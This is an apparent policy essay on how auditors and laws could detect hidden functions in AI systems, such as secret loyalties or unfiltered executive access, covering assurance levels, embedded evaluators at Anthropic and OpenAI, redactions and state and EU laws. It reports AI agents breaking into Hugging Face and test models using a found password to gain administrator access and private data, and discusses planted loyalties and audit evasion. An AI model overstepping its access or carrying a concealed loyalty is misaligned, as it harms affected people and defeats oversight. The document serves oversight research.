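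Checking chips need not take a huge number of inspectors. In 2023, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check enough chips to detect any training run of about 10^25 operations, if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He assumed that each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year and that the chips would have the logging firmware he proposes. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch's count suggests there are already twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

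Operators are likely to object more to what the auditors would see. To check a job properly, an auditor may need its code, data and weights. Baker and colleagues propose checking this material on an isolated group of computers. The auditor would control the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves the room. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor would learn only whether the declared work passed. That would protect the operator's secrets but make it harder for her to investigate anything odd.

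They also warn that a monitoring system could itself concentrate power, particularly if it could switch off other people's chips. They would require several parties to approve any such shutdown. This matters here because a government that monitored every large AI operator could also be running a master system of its own.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to records of how a company allocates its computing power. But only the highest of their four assurance levels would rule out serious deception, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

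### Asking the people who work there

Operators need people as well as chips, and those people might notice signs of an undeclared system. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as data centre technicians and suppliers' staff.

An auditor can interview some of the operator's staff separately and compare their answers with its declarations. Even people who don't know about a hidden system might reveal a discrepancy. A technician might remember repairing a row of servers in March, although the inventory lists them as in storage that month, or an engineer might mention using a model that isn't on the declared list. Agreeing beforehand on a narrow range of questions would protect unrelated secrets, and routinely interviewing many people would make it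 harder for managers to work out who had revealed something.

Interviews can begin much sooner than most technical methods, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. An operator could restrict the secret to a few loyal employees and coach them. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, although managers and maintenance workers might remain.

A large secret project is also easier to detect than a small one. Hundreds of people might notice 5,000 chips doing unexplained work for a month, but one engineer could do the 2,100 chip-hours of fine-tuning over a weekend. The auditor might learn of the fine-tuning only if the engineer, or a colleague who saw the job, told her.

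## How much do today's audits of AI companies see?

Since October 2026, a few outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, have been able to question staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about their work. They work inside the companies and also have access to internal systems, so they see far more than a customer or a visiting tester. But the companies chose these evaluators, decided what to show them and kept some control over what they publish.

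### Four levels of confidence

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now carry out such audits. The levels apply to the whole company because it may have dozens of models, and an accurate audit of only the best-behaved one can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".

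| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
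| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; compute accounting; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties or tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs everywhere and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

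The costs are very rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues derived the last column from the methods available at each level, so it describes what an audit should be able to do rather than a measured detection rate.

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, so she can catch a company that ignores its own safety policy or reports only its best test results. But she still assumes that the parts she samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. An operator hiding a function violates those assumptions, so a clean report at either level is only weak evidence that no hidden function exists.

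At AAL-3, compute accounting should reveal large undeclared training runs. But Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-3 conclusion that covers only runs above an agreed size, and the 2,100 chip-hours of secret fine-tuning in the running example would probably fall far below that size. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader, who expects the company to cheat whenever it can, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

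Only AAL-4 is meant to reveal small hidden training runs and undeclared systems with their safeguards removed, such as an unrestricted copy of the assistant kept for a few executives. Auditors would destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering, inspect buildings unannounced and reward insiders who report unrecorded computing. Several teams would work independently, so that deceiving one team would not be enough.

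The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every company followed that advice, the audits would still depend on the companies being honest. Money is probably a minor obstacle, since several million dollars a year is very little for companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations. The harder problems are that some of the technology does not exist and that a company would have to let auditors look anywhere.

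### How METR got inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for a strict say over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded evaluation teams at work.

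Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that let a company block the publication of confidential information. The contract is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, but it concerns earlier work, not the embedded programmes.

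On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment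 risks.

METR's access is a large improvement on black-box testing. An evaluator with that access would have a good chance of noticing a function like the one that quietly made Claude Fable 5 less helpful to rival AI developers, because many people inside the company must have known about it. But METR sees roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see. If an executive hides a secret loyalty or an unfiltered account from those teams, METR would not automatically see it either.

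The exclusions could also keep relevant evidence from auditors. If "customer data" includes account settings, the exclusion covers the place where an exemption like Alameda's would appear. An operator acting in bad faith could widen the legal exclusion by copying its lawyers into sensitive discussions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank inspection teams are also bigger. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services and he has no inside knowledge of the project, but his estimate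 is hard to dispute.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

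### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR published a much more detailed assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting before the embedded team was announced, and Anthropic regards the two projects as separate. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR figures on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

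METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and criticized the public one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered that understatement.

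METR also learned about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic gave METR these names, and METR understands that the company uses different ones internally. The aliases do no harm in a study of how fast models improve, but they would make it harder to search for undeclared systems, because an auditor who heard an internal codename could not tell whether that model was on her list.

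The public version leaves out much of the basis for METR's conclusions. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic did make redactions, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says they removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions. METR added a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

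METR concedes that the public therefore has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had all the evidence and were still very unsure how to fit it together. The missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress, which is especially important for predicting what comes next. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted it. METR said it had seen no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

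Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

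This argument is reasonable up to a point. A recipe for faster AI research is a real secret that competitors could use, and Anthropic let METR publish a headline finding that was awkward for the company. But an operator hiding something shameful could give the same two reasons, and the redacted pages would look the same. This case differs because METR read the evidence and said how much was missing.

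Earlier reviews left readers in a better position. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The November report also came from an auditor that has been willing to publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

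The terms announced in October appear to allow less redaction than a right to redact any non-public information. They might have made it harder for Anthropic to remove an analysis of bottlenecks. But CNA describes the permitted grounds for redaction as "areas such as" customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture, so the full list may be longer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

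OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. It says these also support its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, will check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it.
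- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow their developers' intentions after training.
- Goodfire will examine the internal computation of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

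Apollo has published the most about its terms. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that the models do not show it in tough tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code, training data and reasoning traces, and can question copies of models saved during training. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

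All of this helps to find models that misbehave against OpenAI's wishes, but it is much less useful for finding a function that OpenAI itself wanted. If the chief executive in the running example ordered engineers to plant a loyalty to him, the model would be doing what its developers intended, so an honest report could still confirm all four of Apollo's claims. Apollo might find the planted examples in the training data, but only if the operator had included that data in the agreed material.

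Under the agreement, Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. It cannot publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model missing from the agreed list ran on a row of servers throughout March. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish a statement the company has confirmed, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to find a log or some other evidence, and its access may not extend to those servers. Apollo could still report the refusal, so readers would know that something was in dispute, though perhaps not what. Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer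 can be mistaken and a report full of rumours would mislead people, but it also lets the operator find out what the auditor has heard.

The operator may also learn which employees contact the assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that when an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something damaging to report would probably hesitate to contact them.

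Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Interviews matter, she said, because staff can tell auditors what the auditors have overlooked. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he too thought the programme fell short.

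OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Assessors can have very deep access to one training run and still know nothing about the rest of the company, and a search for hidden functions depends heavily on that knowledge.

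### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An auditor who publishes something damaging may not be invited back, and the company does not have to say why. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

There is some direct evidence of this pressure. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that they had planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they disclosed that they had edited the report's structure,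 emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also disclosed that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it.

METR had no fee at risk when it made this candid admission. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors pay its costs, and in August METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Taking no fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for the access it needs to do the work its donors pay for.

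Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps when commercial auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They would prefer that insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for audits, but they found little evidence on which arrangement works best and did not recommend one. In the meantime, they want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit and to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

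Goodfire is an example of how close an auditor and an AI company can get. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contracting. An auditor that might later sell itself to the company it audits has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it has already refused one offer.

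Stricter rules would be easier to apply if there were more auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. By that count, Apollo's team at OpenAI would be at least 30% of its staff. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another proposal in the October talks would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of experts worse.

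More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company can ignore the letter, but accepting much less will be more awkward for an evaluator who has signed it.

### Where these audits stand on the scale

The following placements are inferences from the published terms, not ratings by the companies or the auditors.

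METR's embedded team at Anthropic looks like AAL-2. It can use internal documents, interview staff and study the company's practices as well as its models. It already meets the AAL-3 standard in one respect, because Anthropic does not pay METR. But AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model, authority to examine any system and compute accounting good enough to reveal large undeclared training runs. Anthropic has not announced granting any of these, and model architecture is explicitly off limits.

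The November assessment applied AAL-2 methods to a single question, why progress had sped up. METR had figures on how Anthropic used its computing power for training, but to rule out a hidden model, it would have needed to match those figures against chips, electricity and suppliers' records.

At OpenAI, Apollo has roughly the time and depth of access that AAL-2 calls for, but its scope is closer to AAL-1 because it can examine only agreed claims and models. METR's work there is similar because it concerns one training run. Transluce is doing part of an AAL-2 audit by examining OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's work is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers and probably does not belong on the scale. SecureBio's review of one chapter for Anthropic is AAL-1 at most.

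If the company in the running example had embedded evaluators like METR's, they would probably learn about any powerful internal model that hundreds of engineers used every day. They might also notice a secret routing rule if the safety team's tools displayed it. They probably wouldn't discover a loyalty that one executive had fine-tuned into a model over a weekend, or a copy of the model running on servers that no ordinary employee could see. No current audit of either company is designed to rule out these last two.

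### What a redaction rule needs

The test given earlier for legitimate secrecy is whether the auditor knows what she has not seen. Readers of a redacted report likewise need to know what kind of information is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.

An operator can remove a passage from the public report after the auditor has read it, or it can withhold the evidence from the auditor altogether. These practices are often confused. An auditor who has read the removed passage can vouch for the redaction. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria. When evidence is withheld, the auditor can report only that the operator refused to share it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows both practices, so Apollo will need to state in its reports which was used where.

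Before the audit starts, the auditor and the operator should agree on a short, complete list of grounds for redaction. "Any non-public information" is far too broad, because every hidden function is non-public. "Intellectual property" is not much better, since an operator could claim that a secret routing rule is a trade secret. For each redaction, the auditor should state the ground, whether her conclusion depends on the missing material, and whether she agrees that the redaction was necessary.

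The most important protection is a rule that the operator may redact how something works but not the fact that it exists. Suppose an auditor finds that the chief executive has an unfiltered, unrecorded account, and the company asks the auditor to leave it out of the report because attackers might target it. If the company had a broad right to redact, readers would see only a gap, which could just as easily hide a customer's name. Under the narrower rule, the auditor could report that one senior employee has unfiltered and unrecorded access and that the company has withheld the technical details for security reasons. Customers and regulators would then learn what they most need to know, with little revealed to attackers.

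The same protection should apply to whole systems. The auditor should publish how many systems the operator declared, how many she examined and how many she was refused access to, using placeholder names like Model 2 if necessary.

It also helps if every report includes a statement about redactions, even reports with nothing important missing. METR's Frontier Risk Report had one. If auditors always include this statement, readers will notice when it is missing, so an operator cannot hide a gap simply by forbidding the auditor to mention it.

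METR found in November that some secrets are hard to describe without revealing them, so someone other than the public has to read the full version. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would read them and could inspect the audit itself. An opinion article in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would help only if the company did not choose the reviewer. The company's board would be a poor substitute if the directors had approved the hidden function or if the chief executive controlled them.

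Finally, there needs to be a consequence when a company refuses an auditor access. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. If the company in the running example refused to show its auditor the list of accounts exempt from the filters, she would have to report that she could not rule out hidden privileged access, and she could not call the rest of the audit clean.

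## What must operators disclose by law about systems they never release?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could stop inviting them. A law could make these evaluations compulsory. But most laws on advanced AI require detailed reports only when a company releases a model, and the company in the running example never releases its master system. For systems that stay inside a company, American states mainly require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk. In the European Union, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the duties apply to such systems.

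### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, once a company places it on the EU market. The company must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the company must normally also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the Act makes companies send information directly to regulators, whereas California makes them publish much of it.

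Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if three conditions all hold: the company uses the model purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

On a narrow reading of the Act, the master system in the running example is exempt because only the company's engineers use it and because the Act excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. On a broader reading, the Act covers the system because the engineers use it to build the assistant the company sells, so it may count as essential to a product. The assistant is also a restricted copy of the master system, and the company could hardly assess the copy's risks without examining the original.

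The broader reading seems stronger for a master system that writes much of a company's commercial code than for a separate model that a few executives consult about strategy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties or exemptions by themselves, so an operator cannot be sure that a court would accept either reading.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, normally before the model goes on the market. The report covers how the company uses the model, including in developing other models, and how it intends the model to behave. To keep a planted loyalty secret, a company would therefore have to describe the model falsely to the regulator, and the Commission could investigate and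 fine it for doing so. But if the company does not intend to sell the model, it can rely on the narrow reading and send no report.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. The total includes later fine-tuning, so an unrestricted copy of a covered model is covered too. Most of the relevant duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

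A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews these assessments before using a model extensively inside the organisation. However, the company does not have to publish which internal models it has.

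California law requires a developer to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it. The company in the example could therefore give an outside tester access to its master system for months without publishing anything about it.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the use of its internal systems. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must allow access only to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

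The word "any" leaves a gap because a company summarises only the assessments it has made, so a system it has never assessed may not appear in the summary. Failing to assess the system would probably violate the company's own framework, but the state could not detect the violation from the summary.

As introduced in 2025, two other Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, would not have required an operator to declare a system it kept for itself. SB 813 proposed private bodies that could certify AI developers who volunteered, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

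### Which hidden functions count as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 does not mention hidden functions, so whether a company has to report one depends mainly on the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model also has to do one of three things:

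- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An assistant whose advice favours suppliers owned by the chief executive does none of these. It could cost customers a lot of money over several years without creating a reportable risk.

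A chief executive's use of the unfiltered system for a large cyberattack might also fall outside the definition, because he would be directing the model and it would not be acting without human oversight. The law deals mainly with models that act on their own or help people make weapons, whereas the coups that Davidson and colleagues worry about depend on models that obey the wrong person.

The third item on the list gives a regulator the best argument that the law covers secret loyalties. If a company sold an army a model that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, the model would arguably be evading the control of its user. The company would have to include the loyalty in an assessment if it could foresee the loyalty causing more than 50 deaths. But a company that planted such a loyalty would be very unlikely to write that assessment.

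Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an executive acting alone planted a hidden loyalty in a model and the company found it a year later, the company would have to report it only if the change had led to death or injury, or if the model had deceived the company's monitoring in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk.

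SB 53's ban on false statements is more useful, because it also covers unreleased models. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. If a large developer's framework promises to log all internal use, but the chief executive has an unlogged account, a statement that the company follows its framework is false. The state could act on that false statement even if the account posed no catastrophic risk.

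The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it may also protect a safety team whose managers have deceived it.

A company can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law does not forbid a company from redacting the fact that something exists, although the rule proposed in the previous section would. Keeping the originals at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

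### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

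New York's amended RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, large developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that this office can write its own rules to implement the Act. It might use that power to specify what a summary must contain, such as a list of the systems the company assessed.

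Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that, unlike the other two laws, it requires yearly independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings.

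The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. She could argue that this includes records of computing use, because she can't confirm that the framework covers every frontier model without checking how many there are. The company could reply that she only needs the documents for the models it has declared. The law does not mention computing records, staff interviews or tests of models, so the outcome is uncertain.

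The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or keep copies. These limits help protect trade secrets. But if she cannot keep a copy of the list of models, she will have trouble noticing a year later that one has disappeared.

The company publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either authority asks for access to the report, the company can still redact it, so the auditor may see important evidence that neither authority receives.

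Illinois will also require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement from 2027. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could add these people to her list of possible beneficiaries. The law does not list the company's models among the required items, but it lets the agency require other information.

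The four laws compare as follows:

| Law | Does it reach a system used only inside the company? | Who receives the information? | Would a company have to report a hidden function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but more likely if the company's products depend on the system | The AI Office, partly on request | Only if the Act covers the system; signatories to the Code also describe its intended behaviour |
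| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the framework, risk summaries and incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services; the public sees the framework | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk or leads to a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, in much the same way | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the public sees the framework | As in California |
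| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, and a yearly audit checks compliance | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General; the auditor sees unredacted documents | As in California, although the auditor might find others |

### Systems that belong to a government

These laws mostly leave out governments. The Illinois General Assembly defined a developer as a person or a nongovernmental organisation, so a public agency that trained its own master system would not have to report it. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

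Under California's SB 53, lawful activity of the federal government cannot count as a catastrophic risk. The law also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a military contract forbade a company from telling anyone about a model, the company could argue that it should leave that model out of its summaries, and the state might never learn that the contract existed.

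### What investors learned about Anthropic

American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. Those can include facts about unreleased systems, although the law does not deal with AI specifically.

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the company disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. Outsiders therefore learned about a training run that had not yet produced a model.

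The filing also described four models that reached external computer systems during safety evaluations, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system. It then obtained more login details, changed settings and accessed a person's private data. Hindustan Times calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so some of the incidents may be the same.

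SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to make any of this public. Delaying a training run is neither a deployment nor a critical safety incident. The breaches involved no reported deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight. Even if Anthropic had covered the breaches in a summary for California, the state would have kept the summary confidential.

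Investors cared about the pause because, as Anthropic warned them, pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. The exemption for Alameda was material to FTX because it allowed billions of dollars to disappear, but a hidden function that makes an assistant discreetly favour its owner might never affect the accounts.

Private companies that are not selling shares to the public may not have to file anything, so an auditor can't count on learning even this much about every operator.

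### Proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors much better access than any of the state laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would have to pay for a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois, but the auditor would also have the right to question staff and examine systems.

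The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Its assessors would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, so a company could fail even if it followed its own framework perfectly. The bill explicitly applies these assessments to internal use.

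Assessors would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the company at the same time. Simultaneous delivery matters because OpenAI's comments influenced the report on the Hugging Face attack. The assessors would also have to describe any important limits on what they could see. If they learned that a company's earlier account of its corrective measures was wrong or misleading, they would have seven days to tell the department. Officials could read the unredacted reports and challenge redactions in the public versions.

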